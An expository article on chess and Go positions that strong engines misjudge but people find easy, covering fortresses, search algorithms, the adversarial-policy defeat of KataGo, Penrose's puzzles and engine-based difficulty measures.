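# Positions That Superhuman Chess and Go Engines Get Wrong and People Find Easy

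## How chess and Go engines choose moves, and how difficulty is measured

A chess or Go engine is a program that plays the game or evaluates its positions. The best engines surpassed human players years ago. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997, and the Go program AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. McShane (2025) reports in *Man and machine* that a version of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world's second-ranked player, 14 to 2 in a series of fast online games, despite starting each game without one of its knights. Yet engines this strong misjudge some positions that an ordinary club player judges correctly.

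In April 2025, Stockfish, the usual winner of engine championships, played White against Leela and evaluated its position as an almost certain win. Leela gave up its queen and set up a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold because the stronger side cannot break in. McShane writes that people can easily see that White's queen and rooks have no square to enter by. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

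The Go example comes from a game that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, lost to an opponent trained only to beat it. KataGo's stones in one corner formed a closed loop (a cyclic group), and the opponent surrounded them over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur, analysed the game for *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project website of Wang, Gleave and colleagues. He thought someone with a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

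### Alpha-beta search

To choose a move, an engine looks ahead and assigns a number, called an evaluation, to the positions where it stops looking. Stockfish looks ahead by alpha-beta search, which refines an older rule called minimax. Under minimax, the program lists its legal moves, then every reply to each, then every answer to those, down to a fixed depth. It evaluates the positions at that depth and works back up, giving each earlier position the highest value among its successors if White is to move and the lowest if Black is. It then plays the move that keeps the best value against the best replies. Depth counts half-moves, so a mate in five needs depth nine.

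A full search of this kind cannot look far ahead. White has 20 legal moves at the start of the game and usually more later, and the Stockfish developers estimate that even at millions of positions a second the program would get no further than depth eight to ten. Alpha-beta search chooses the same move as full minimax but skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Suppose the program has found that one White move leads to +0.5 against Black's best reply. It then turns to a second White move, and the first Black reply it tries leads to −1.0. Black may have an even better reply, but the second move is already worth −1.0 at most, so White will not choose it and the program can skip the remaining replies.

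Stockfish also makes risky cuts to its search. It discards moves that look poor by various rules of thumb, or searches them only shallowly, and it follows checks and other forcing lines deeper than the rest. For version 15.1, its developers report a branching factor of about 1.5 at high depth, compared with 20 to 40 legal moves in a typical position. They accept that the engine therefore overlooks some short mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

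For decades, chess engines evaluated the positions at the end of their search with a weighted sum. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives Stockfish's 2016 version as v = φ(s)·w, where φ(s) lists features of the position s, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and w holds a weight for each. The sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, so the engine first plays out any pending captures and checks. Since version 12, Stockfish has instead evaluated positions with NNUE, a small neural network designed to run fast on ordinary processors. The developers trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network, so the two engines are less independent than their search methods would suggest.

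Stockfish displays its evaluation in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. The developers have since rescaled it so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, while 0.00 means a nearly certain draw. They fitted the scale to games Stockfish played against itself, so it should be about right on average for the kinds of position common in those games, but it may be far off for kinds that rarely occur in them.

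Searching deeper does not always help with such positions. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no use for them. Stockfish scores it as winning for White until the search comes within reach of the 50-move rule, which makes a game drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. This is probably because every line short of that point ends in a position with the same extra material, so minimax returns the same wrong score at depth 20 and at depth 40.

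### Monte Carlo tree search and self-play

KataGo and Leela search differently, using a method that DeepMind brought to chess in 2017 with AlphaZero. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, which the engine uses to decide which moves are worth examining. A value network estimates the result. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) explain that the two are usually branches of a single neural network with shared early layers. They compare the policy network to a player's intuition and the tree search to playing moves out in one's head.

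The search builds a tree of positions, one position at a time:

1. Start from the position on the board and walk down the tree. At each step take the move c with the highest value of V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it once.
3. Carry the network's value back up the path, updating the average at every position on the way and adding one to each visit count.
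4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then play the move with the most visits.

Wu (2020) gives this formula for KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. V(c) is the average value of all positions searched after move c, P(c) is the probability the policy network gives the move, N(c) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The second term is large for a move that has a high policy probability but few visits, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits.

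A low policy probability can keep a move out of the search for a long time. Wu gives an untried move an initial value up to 0.2 below that of the position it is played from. With his constants, and if the moves already tried all look equally good, a move with a policy probability of 1% gets its first visit after roughly 500 visits to the position. A move at 0.1% gets its first visit after roughly 35,000. If only one move saves the position, and the network has learned to give moves of that type a very low probability, the search may never try it.

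Visits are also the usual measure of how much a program of this kind searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo's policy network plays about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and that KataGo is well above the best humans at 4,096 visits a move. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. Visits are not directly comparable to the positions Stockfish searches. In 2017 AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, but AlphaZero compensated by choosing its positions better.

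Minimax passes single values up the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the result of the search. Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations of all the positions it searches below a move, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors therefore tend to cancel out. This works when some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the network overrates every position with a certain feature, and that feature persists through every continuation, averaging does not reduce the error.

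These programs evaluate positions as chances of winning or as expected results. In chess, AlphaZero and the early Leela networks counted a draw as half a win, so an evaluation of one half could mean a dead draw or a position that either side might win. Leela's networks since July 2019 return separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. KataGo gives a win probability and an expected margin in points.

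The networks get their knowledge from self-play, that is, from games in which the program faces a copy of itself. At the end of each game AlphaZero's training process records the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

for the positions in that game. The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy probabilities p towards π, the share of visits that the search gave each move a. The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing large. A better network makes for a better search, whose results then train a still better network. AlphaZero went through 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go in this way, starting from random play.

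Gleave and colleagues point out that self-play always gives a program an opponent of the right strength, a copy of itself. But the program trains only on positions that the two copies' own moves lead to, and if both copies misjudge the same shape, neither will exploit the other's mistake. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like his struggle to judge groups of stones that form a loop, which are very rare in normal play.

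### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

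An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can capture a surrounded group with only one eye by filling its outside liberties and then playing in the eye. Two separate eyes prevent this, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone played in either eye alone has no liberties and captures nothing. A group is alive if it has two eyes or a sure way of making them. A surrounded group that cannot make them is usually dead, unless it can capture some of the stones around it. Players often leave dead stones on the board and resolve their status at the end of the game.

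A game of Go ends when both sides pass. Each player scores a point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround, and White typically gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. The half point rules out a tie, so every position is a win for one side if both play correctly.

### Puzzle ratings

Chess players have long measured each other with the Elo system, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. Training sites apply the same arithmetic to puzzles. If the solver has rating S and the puzzle has rating D, the solver's expected success rate is

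E = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − S)/400)).

For a solver rated 1500 and a puzzle rated 1700, the exponent is 200/400, or 0.5. Ten to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, and 1/(1 + 3.16) is about 0.24, so the solver should succeed 24% of the time. The table in *About Ratings*, a help page on a chess-training site, has the same figure. The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when the puzzle is rated 400 points higher.

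The same formula can be used to calculate the puzzle's rating from solvers' results. In its announcement *New Puzzles are here!*, the free chess site Lichess described each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle, in which the winner gains rating points and the loser loses them. In the simplest version, the puzzle's rating changes by K × (E − result), where E is the solver's expected result, the actual result is 1 for a solution and 0 for a failure, and K sets the size of the change. With K at 20, a 1500 player who solves the 1700 puzzle lowers its rating by 15.2 points, and one who fails raises it by 4.8. If such players succeed 24% of the time, the gains and losses balance and the rating stays about the same. If they succeed more often, the rating falls until the expected success rate matches the actual one.

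Lichess uses Glicko-2, a later system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Miłosz and Kapusta (2024), in *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers*, note that a reliable rating takes hundreds of attempts by players of varying skill. Ratings in their set of 4.2 million Lichess puzzles average 1516, with a standard deviation of 543. The uncertainty is mostly between 80 and 90 points, but often above 200 for puzzles that few people have tried. Ratings can therefore reliably order two puzzles that are 400 points apart, but ordering two rated 1600 and 1650 is close to guessing.

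These ratings measure how hard people find it to produce the right moves, and Stockfish determines which moves count as right. Lichess built its collection, which stood at 6,057,356 puzzles in July 2026, by going through 600 million analysed games, re-examining the interesting positions with Stockfish, and keeping those in which each move of the solution is the only good one. A position that Stockfish misjudges will tend to be left out or to enter with the wrong answer, so puzzle databases are a poor place to look for engine failures, though they are good evidence about human difficulty. The LessWrong essay describes a puzzle that apparently had the wrong answer. Its author and a friend worked out that the position was a draw, and the site marked them wrong. When they stepped through the engine's own line, its evaluation also changed to a draw. The position has since been lost, so nobody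 can check the story, but the mechanism is plausible.

### Difficulty orderings and reversals

A difficulty ordering ranks positions from easiest to hardest for a given player or group of players. The obvious basis is the success rate, which for people is the share of solvers who get the position right. An engine with fixed settings tends to give the same answer every time, so its success rate has to come from running it with various settings, such as different search budgets or network versions. The rates in this table are invented.

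| Position | People | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| A: fork in two moves | 90% | 99% |
| B: blocked position, drawn despite extra material | 80% | 20% |
| C: mating attack in four moves | 45% | 98% |
| D: forced win in fifteen moves | 10% | 95% |

The order for people is A, B, C, D, and for the engine it is A, C, D, B. Of the six possible pairs, four are in the same order in both rankings (A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D) and two are reversals, or pairs in opposite order (B–C and B–D). Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversals, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1.

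A reversal can occur even when the engine does better than people on every position. If the engine's rate on B rose to 85%, it would beat the human solvers on every position in the table, but both reversals would remain.

Both reversals involve the same position, B, and without it the two orders would match perfectly. In a large collection, one such position has little effect on the average. If one of n positions is easiest in one ordering and hardest in the other, and the orderings otherwise agree, that position reverses n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/n. For a thousand positions, that is 0.2%. Human and engine difficulty can therefore correlate highly overall despite a few extreme reversals.

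A single rating scale also cannot show a reversal, in which people do better on one of two puzzles and an engine does better on the other. In the Elo formula, the expected score E falls as the puzzle's rating D rises, whatever the solver's rating S, so the formula predicts that every solver will do better on the lower-rated puzzle. Comparing people with an engine therefore requires a separate scale for each.

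For the two positions at the start, the evidence that people find them easy is the opinion of two strong players, which is weaker evidence than a measured success rate. McShane is a grandmaster, and Pelrine plays Go at 6 dan, an expert amateur grade. Pelrine said that a person would find the encirclement of the loop "quite easy to spot" (quoted in Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*). Both are probably right about what weaker players see, because the positions are so plain, but neither account reports how many club players get the position right.

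### Evaluation errors and move errors

An evaluation error is a wrong judgment about who is winning, whether or not the move that follows is good. A move error is a move that worsens the true result of the position. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, count move errors by testing engines against tablebases, which hold the exact result of every chess position with up to seven pieces. They record a mistake when the engine's move turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They leave out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse.

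An engine can misjudge a position and still choose the right moves. Datta's *CHESS#1244* describes a position by the mathematician Roger Penrose in which Black is far ahead in material but the board is completely locked. Engines assess Black as winning, yet an engine playing White finds the right moves and draws, while its evaluation still shows a loss. To choose a move, a program only has to compare its options, so an error that lowers every option's score by the same amount doesn't change its choice. The engine can choose wrongly when the error affects only some options, for instance when it can either keep a real advantage or trade into a blocked position that it overrates.

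Stockfish clearly made an evaluation error in its April 2025 game against Leela. It is uncertain whether it also made a move error, because there were far too many pieces on the board to check with a tablebase. If Leela's fortress was already available, White may have had no winning move.

Match results and Elo ratings reflect errors in an engine's moves, not in its evaluations, so an engine can misjudge a whole class of positions without hurting its rating, as long as it rarely has to choose between entering one and avoiding it. This also makes the fault less likely to be fixed. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of test games, and a commenter on the LessWrong essay explained that code for detecting fortresses has not historically added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. These misjudgments matter more to people who use an engine to analyse their games, since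 the evaluation is a large part of what they want from it.

In the KataGo game, the two errors came one after the other. Before move 189, a favourable evaluation was correct because KataGo could still save its loop and win, but it chose the wrong move. After move 189 the game was lost, so any favourable evaluation was an error. Wang and colleagues found that in games of this kind KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The same kind of evaluation error probably caused the wrong move. To compare defending the loop with playing elsewhere, the search had to evaluate positions in which KataGo had played elsewhere and the loop could no longer be saved. If the value network scored those positions as wins too, the defending move would have shown no advantage.

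## Chess fortresses and search engines, 1970s to 2017

In most chess positions, a large material advantage wins. The stronger side exchanges pieces, captures more pawns, promotes a pawn and gives checkmate. Against a fortress, this plan fails because the stronger side cannot break through. The weaker side draws by moving back and forth until the players agree to a draw or the fifty-move rule ends the game.

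In most fortresses, the stronger side has no useful pawn break (a pawn advance that forces open a line), and its king has no route into the defender's position. The defender also needs spare waiting moves, because chess does not allow a player to pass. Without them, a defence that looks solid can collapse through zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse.

In one example with only four pieces, White has a king, a bishop that moves on light squares and a pawn on the h-file, and Black has only a king, on h8. A bishop is worth about three pawns, so White is about four pawns ahead. But the pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square that the bishop can never attack. Black draws by moving the king back and forth between h8 and g8. White's king cannot guard h8 while Black's king is on g8, because it would have to move next to the black king. If White covers every square around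 h8 while Black's king is there, Black has no legal move but is not in check, which is stalemate and also a draw. With a dark-squared bishop, White would win. An engine with a tablebase can look up the result.

Walls of pawns can hold with many more pieces on the board, too many for any tablebase. Roger Penrose used such a wall in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and White's pawns move up the board.

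```
8  . . . . . . k r
7  . . . . . b . p
6  . . p . . . p P
5  r p P p . p P .
4  p P . P p P . .
3  P . . . P . . .
2  . K . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's eight pawns form an unbroken chain from a3 to h6. On every file a white pawn stands directly in front of a black one, so no pawn can advance and no rook can get past. Black's light-squared bishop cannot attack the white pawns, which all stand on dark squares. Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, worth about 13 pawns, but cannot use them to break through, and White's king has plenty of room behind the chain for waiting moves. White's only possible mistake is to capture the rook on a5 with the b4 pawn, which breaks the chain and frees Black's b5 pawn to advance.

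### Why deeper search returns the same score

Let V(s, d) be the minimax value of a position s at depth d, with positive numbers favouring White. V(s, 0) is the engine's evaluation of s.

Suppose every position within N half-moves of s has the same evaluation c. Then V is c at depth 0 for all of them. If V is c at depth d − 1, then at depth d the engine takes the highest or lowest of a set of numbers that all equal c, which is again c. So V(s, d) = c for every depth d up to N, and the extra search adds no information.

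Real positions do not meet this condition exactly, because either side can make a move that changes the evaluation. If White is the stronger side, White can lower the score by giving away a queen, and Black can raise it by opening the wall. Minimax search avoids both kinds of move, because it picks the highest value for White and the lowest for Black. The value therefore stays at c as long as each side always has a move that keeps the material and the wall intact. When the evaluation shifts a little as pieces change squares, the minimax value stays within the same narrow range.

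The search can find the draw only through repetition, which the stronger side can usually avoid for a long time, or through the fifty-move rule. That rule requires 100 half-moves, fifty by each side, without a capture or pawn move. If k of them have already been played, the search must reach a depth of 100 − k before the rule affects the score. At the branching factor of 1.5 that Stockfish's developers report, a search to depth 100 covers about 4 × 10¹⁷ positions, which would take more than 180 years at 70 million a second. In practice, the engine has to shuffle its pieces for many moves before its search can reach the draw. Later engines have the same problem. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a fortress, built by a Leela network, that Stockfish still scored at +7 after searching 11 billion positions.

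Even when the search reaches far enough ahead to include the fifty-move rule, the score does not always fall to zero. The engine playing the stronger side compares a draw with its best way of restarting the count by a capture or a pawn move. If it can give up a pawn and still be ahead on material, it scores that line at about c − 1, which is better than 0, and plays it. The wrong evaluation did no harm until then, but now it can lose the game.

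### The horizon effect

In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) called a different failure of limited search the horizon effect. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop on a4. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* says that any human player can see immediately that the bishop is lost.

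The program in the example searches three half-moves deep and then plays out captures only. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black's c-pawn advances and attacks it, and the program finds that it loses the bishop. It then tries pushing a pawn to e5, where it threatens a knight. Black has to capture the pawn, and the bishop's retreat to b3 is now the third half-move. Advancing Black's c-pawn is not a capture, so the program doesn't search that move and scores the bishop as safe. It has given up a pawn for nothing, and on the next turn it still can't save the bishop. It would then probably give up a rook for a bishop to put off the loss again. Berliner had watched programs do this five or six times in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

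He also described a positive form, in which the program takes a gain within its search depth even though it could get more by waiting. In one of his positions, White can push a pawn at once and win a knight for it, or make two bishop moves first and then promote the pawn safely. A program that looks three half-moves ahead pushes the pawn at once.

The horizon effect differs from the fortress problem in that it involves a specific event that is about to happen, here the loss of the bishop within a few moves. A slightly deeper search finds the loss, although Berliner warned that a longer delay can push it out of range again. In a fortress, no continuation ever makes progress, and a search cannot establish this by examining any one of them. The horizon effect also leads directly to bad moves, while a program can misjudge a fortress for a whole game without playing a bad move.

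Another of Berliner's positions, with a small change, shows both kinds of problem. The pawns are locked, White is a pawn ahead, and only the kings and one white pawn can move. White wins by walking the king around the end of the pawn chain and attacking from behind. Because programs in 1974 searched only five half-moves ahead, Berliner expected all of them to move the king to the centre and then fail to find the winning plan. With one more pawn on each side, on b4 and b5, the king's route closes and the position is a draw, though White is still a pawn ahead.

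Faster machines solved the winning version. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, asked entrants in that year's computer world championship to try it, and every program solved it in three to twenty seconds. They relied on transposition tables, which store the results for positions already searched so that a program need not search them again when a different order of moves leads to them. This helped because so few pieces could move that the same positions kept recurring. Belle, the strongest chess machine of the early 1980s, failed to find the win with its table switched off. McCarthy argued that a person solves the position with much less computation, by noticing that the black king must stay near the white pawn to stop it, so its exact moves do not matter. He tested only the version with a win, which a program can find by searching far enough, and not the version with the extra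 pawns, which has no win to find.

### Deep Thought and the pawn wall

Penrose reported that Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, played White in the pawn-wall position, took the rook and lost. He commented that even a beginner would have drawn by moving the king about behind the pawns. Both the report and the comment come from a reader of Penrose's book, whom Whittington (1995) quotes in *Computer Judgment*, part of a discussion among chess programmers.

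If the story is accurate, the program got both the evaluation and the move wrong. By a plain count of material, White is 13 pawns behind if it leaves the rook alone and 8 behind if it takes it, although leaving the rook actually draws and taking it loses. The capture therefore scores five pawns better until the program searches deeply enough to find Black's breakthrough. The evaluation error was much larger for the quiet king moves than for the capture, so it changed the program's choice of move.

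One participant in the discussion gave the position to a commercial program on a 33 MHz Macintosh. After an hour and twenty minutes, at depth 17, it moved the king instead and scored the game as level. The reason for that score is unclear, since the fifty-move rule was still far beyond its search depth.

Several programmers replied that they could have fixed the problem easily. Walter Ravenek's program Arthur already had code that checked for a continuous chain of pawns, none of which the stronger side could capture. He had switched it off because it slowed the evaluation and almost never mattered. Peter Gillgasch pointed out that the test takes about three machine instructions with all sixteen pawns on the board, but becomes much harder once some pawns are gone. Whittington first dismissed the position as contrived. Two days later he had partly changed his mind, because real games also contain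 fortresses and a more general test might be worth the slower evaluation.

### The Penrose Institute's position

In March 2017 Penrose returned to the subject, publishing a new position to launch an institute for the study of consciousness. It is the locked position that Datta described, with White to move.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
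3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's four pawns, but Black can move only the bishops. All three move on dark squares, so they cannot attack White's pawns, which stand on light squares. They also cannot check White's king if it stays on light squares, and it always has another light square to go to. White therefore draws by moving only the king.

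The engines of the time all scored this position as an easy win for Black. Doggers reports in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still scored Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) lists scores of 31.72 from Fritz 13 and 24.91 from Houdini 5, the latter at depth 34.

The institute announced that Black's bishops force a computer into a search beyond all the computing power on Earth. This is true if the computer has to examine every line of play, since Black has about 20 bishop moves and White about 5 king moves at each turn, and fifty moves by each side produce around 10¹⁰⁰ lines. But most of those lines pass through the same positions. As long as White leaves the pawns alone, only the white king and the bishops move. The bishops can be placed on the 26 free dark squares in 2,600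 ways, and the king has at most 48 squares left, so there are at most about 125,000 arrangements. A home computer could work through all of them, as tablebase programs do. An ordinary engine does not do this during a game, and has to search as far as the fifty-move rule instead.

Removing bishops makes the search easier. There are about 16,000 arrangements with two bishops and about 1,300 with one. ChessBase found that Fritz 13 recognised the draw within seconds with one bishop, but not in any reasonable time with two. A reply to zenpawn's *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on a forum for engine programmers, reports that the engine Komodo also recognised the draw immediately with one bishop.

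Strong engines still drew with White, as Datta noted, so only their evaluation was wrong. Penrose later accepted this for Fritz and Stockfish, in a statement quoted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020). Here too, White can capture a rook, which would look like a gain of five pawns. The engine probably declines because the capture frees Black's pieces to give checkmate soon enough for the search to find it.

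Penrose found wrong moves only in programs set to a low level of skill. Playing Black, some of them avoided a draw by repetition, lost their bishops one after another and eventually let White's c-pawn promote. He conceded that getting them to do this took trickery and a great deal of patience.

ChessBase considered an older study a much better test. White is about eight pawns behind and has to sacrifice more material to set up the draw. Engines playing White choose another move and lose, so they get the move wrong as well as the evaluation. For almost forty years, computers had also been drawing positions that they scored as lost. Friedel (2017), in *Computer chess history*, recalls a 1978 game in which the most powerful computer in the world did this against a strong international master.

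### What Penrose concluded

Penrose used the two positions to illustrate a larger claim. McCarthy (1995), reviewing *Shadows of the Mind* in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, summarises this claim as the view that nobody can explain natural minds or build artificial ones without new physics. The formal part of the argument uses Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable. Penrose holds that mathematicians can see the truth of such sentences by an insight that no step-by-step procedure can supply. A review in Plus, a mathematics magazine, mentions the chess computer and its pawn barrier as one of the book's examples of understanding. By 2017 Penrose was suggesting that the brain might depend on quantum effects, and the institute hoped to scan the brains of people who solved the new position fastest.

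In reply to the formal argument, McCarthy said that a program can also construct the unprovable sentence and then add it to its axioms, as a mathematician would. This raises technical questions about how long either can continue, and McCarthy doubted that ordinary human thought depends on the answer.

The chess positions give little support to Penrose's larger claim about computation. They show that programs with a certain kind of evaluation and search misjudge locked positions. They would support a claim about computation in general only if no program could judge them correctly, and Ravenek's program had code for the 1994 wall a year after the book appeared. The usual reply, that engines hold the draw anyway, is a weaker objection. It shows that the engine can play the position, but Penrose was talking about understanding it, and a score of −28 in a dead draw is good evidence that the engine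 does not understand it.

A defender of Penrose could answer that the program merely applied a rule about pawn chains that a person had worked out, whereas someone who has never seen such a wall can work out the rule on the spot. That fairly describes how the programs of 1995 acquired their knowledge, but it does not show that a program could never acquire such knowledge for itself. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, later had some success on Penrose-type positions with a team of AlphaZero players that had learned chess by self-play.

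No one published a success rate for people either. The institute expected an average player to see the draw, and ChessBase called it trivially easy. Both are probably right, because the argument for a draw takes only three observations.

### Nakamura against Rybka

A person who knows about this weakness can steer a game towards positions that expose it. Hikaru Nakamura did this in 2008 against Rybka, then one of the best engines in the world, in a three-minute game on the Internet Chess Club, according to Copeland in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*.

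Nakamura played Black and let Rybka advance its pawns until the position was completely blocked. He then gave up both his rooks for minor pieces. Chess players call each such trade an exchange and value it at about two pawns, so Rybka was about four pawns ahead, but its rooks had nowhere to go. It shuffled its pieces until a draw under the fifty-move rule came within range of its search. Cloutier (2017), in *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers*, places the turning point around move 180, when Rybka gave back a couple of pawns to avoid the draw. This is the case in which an engine compares 0 with c − 1, since by its own count Rybka would still be about three pawns ahead after giving up one. Nakamura's pawns then advanced too slowly for Rybka's search to have found the danger.

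*Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* adds that Rybka, by then very short of time, missed a chance to build its own fortress. If that fortress would have held, the pawn sacrifice was a serious mistake but did not lose the game, and the move error in the strict sense came later. Nakamura promoted most of his pawns to bishops and gave checkmate on move 271.

The game shows how an evaluation error that is harmless in itself can lead to a loss, but it is a single fast game against a 2008 engine. Cloutier notes that the same trick does not work against more recent engines.

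### Guid and Bratko's method

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) identifies fortresses by checking whether the evaluation levels off as the search deepens, a test that works with any engine. In a won position, the evaluation normally rises because deeper search finds further progress, such as another captured pawn or a promotion. Several moves in a fortress also tend to have almost the same score, since none of them makes progress.

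Their main example comes from a well-known game in which Laszlo Hazai, playing Black, offered his queen and Arshak Petrosian took it with a knight. Every leading engine that Guid and Bratko tried took it too. Black recaptures with a pawn and then locks the whole board with a few more pawn moves, so White's queen cannot get through. White could instead have won slowly but with certainty by bringing the king and knight round to attack a pawn on a5, so taking the queen is a move error as well as an evaluation error. After the board is locked, Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20. Petrosian, who later became a grandmaster, also missed the danger, so this fortress was not easy for people to foresee either, although it is easy to recognize once built.

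In a wider test, Guid and Bratko ran Rybka and Houdini 1.5a on twelve positions that the endgame authority Mark Dvoretsky classifies as fortresses in his manual, searching each to depths from 2 to 20 half-moves. In all twelve, both engines' evaluations levelled off at some depth and barely changed beyond it. Houdini's varied slightly, but by much less than expected in a position that was really won.

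Guid and Bratko also looked at a position that resembles a fortress but is not one. White can break through by giving up two of the last three pawns, starting with a pawn move to g4. At its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend this move even at depth 30. When they made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the pawn move scored highest at depth 17. The difference probably comes from the shortcuts described earlier, which make engines search bad-looking moves less deeply. The pawn move's score started well below the others but kept rising with depth, while theirs stayed flat. Guid and Bratko therefore suggest that when the scores of the best moves stop rising, the user should have the engine score every move and look for one whose score is still rising. Scoring every move to depth 12 took less than ten seconds on their computer.

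The same position exposes a weakness in the test, because flat scores show only that the engine is making no progress, not that progress is impossible. At normal settings the scores of the leading moves were flat up to depth 20, as in a fortress, although White was winning. Guid and Bratko describe a clearer case, in which an older version of Rybka gave every winning position with king and rook against a lone king the same score, 4.92, at any depth from 4 up, unless it could search all the way to mate. When it searched ten half-moves ahead, it failed to give mate within fifty moves in 19 games out of 100, although mate was only sixteen moves away at the start.

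The experiment did not measure how often this would mislead a user, because all twelve positions were known fortresses. Measuring false alarms would also require a large set of won positions and a fixed rule for how flat the score must be to indicate a fortress. Tsvetkov proposed such a rule in *Endgame fortress handling*, a post on a programmers' forum. An engine would flag a possible fortress when it is more than three pawns ahead and its score then fails to rise by more than half a pawn. Guid and Bratko left such details to later work, and recommended the method for correspondence chess and for composing studies, where a person has hours to question the engine's score.

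## Estimating human difficulty from engine search, 2006 to 2019

An engine that searches a position to depth 2, then 3, then 4 reports its best move at each depth. In some positions that move never changes, but in others the best move at depth 4 turns out at depth 10 to lose a piece. People also look ahead, though much less far, so they may go wrong in the same positions as an engine's shallow searches. If so, an engine could estimate a position's difficulty for humans without the hundreds of attempts that a puzzle rating needs.

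### Changes in the preferred move

In 2006, Guid and Bratko compared fourteen world champions in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*. They ran the engine Crafty on more than 37,000 positions from title matches and recorded how much worse each champion's moves were, on average, than Crafty's choices. That average favours calm players, whose positions offer fewer chances to go wrong. To correct for this, they needed a measure of how complex each position was.

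They searched each position to every depth from 2 to 12. Let m(d) be the preferred move at depth d, and let E₁(d) and E₂(d) be the evaluations of the best and second-best moves at that depth. The complexity of the position is

C = Σ |E₁(d) − E₂(d)|, summed over the depths d from 3 to 12 at which m(d) ≠ m(d − 1).

Here is an example with invented evaluations at five depths, in pawns.

| Depth | Best move | Second-best move | New preferred move? | Added to C |
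|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, +0.40 | B, +0.30 | – | – |
| 3 | A, +0.35 | B, +0.30 | no | 0 |
| 4 | B, +0.50 | A, +0.20 | yes | 0.30 |
| 5 | B, +0.55 | C, +0.50 | no | 0 |
| 6 | C, +1.20 | B, +0.60 | yes | 0.60 |

The total is 0.90. A simple count of the changes would overstate the difficulty when an engine switches back and forth between equally good moves, since a person can safely play any of them. Weighting each change by the gap in evaluation makes such switches count for almost nothing.

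The results matched the champions' reputations. Wilhelm Steinitz and Mikhail Tal, both known for wild attacking games, had the highest average complexity, at 0.41 and 0.40. José Raúl Capablanca, known for simple, clear play, had the lowest, at 0.28. He also had the smallest average loss per move, but Vladimir Kramnik ranked above him once Guid and Bratko adjusted for complexity.

Guid and Bratko also found that the champions' average loss rose steadily with complexity, and they took this as evidence that the measure is valid. The evidence is weaker than it looks because Crafty calculated both the loss and the complexity. When the gaps between moves are wide, a wrong choice produces a larger loss, so the average can rise even if wrong choices become no more frequent. In Guid and Bratko's data, the champions found the best move more often when it was far better than the second-best. Guid and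 Bratko suggested a psychological study to test whether the measure reflects cognitive difficulty.

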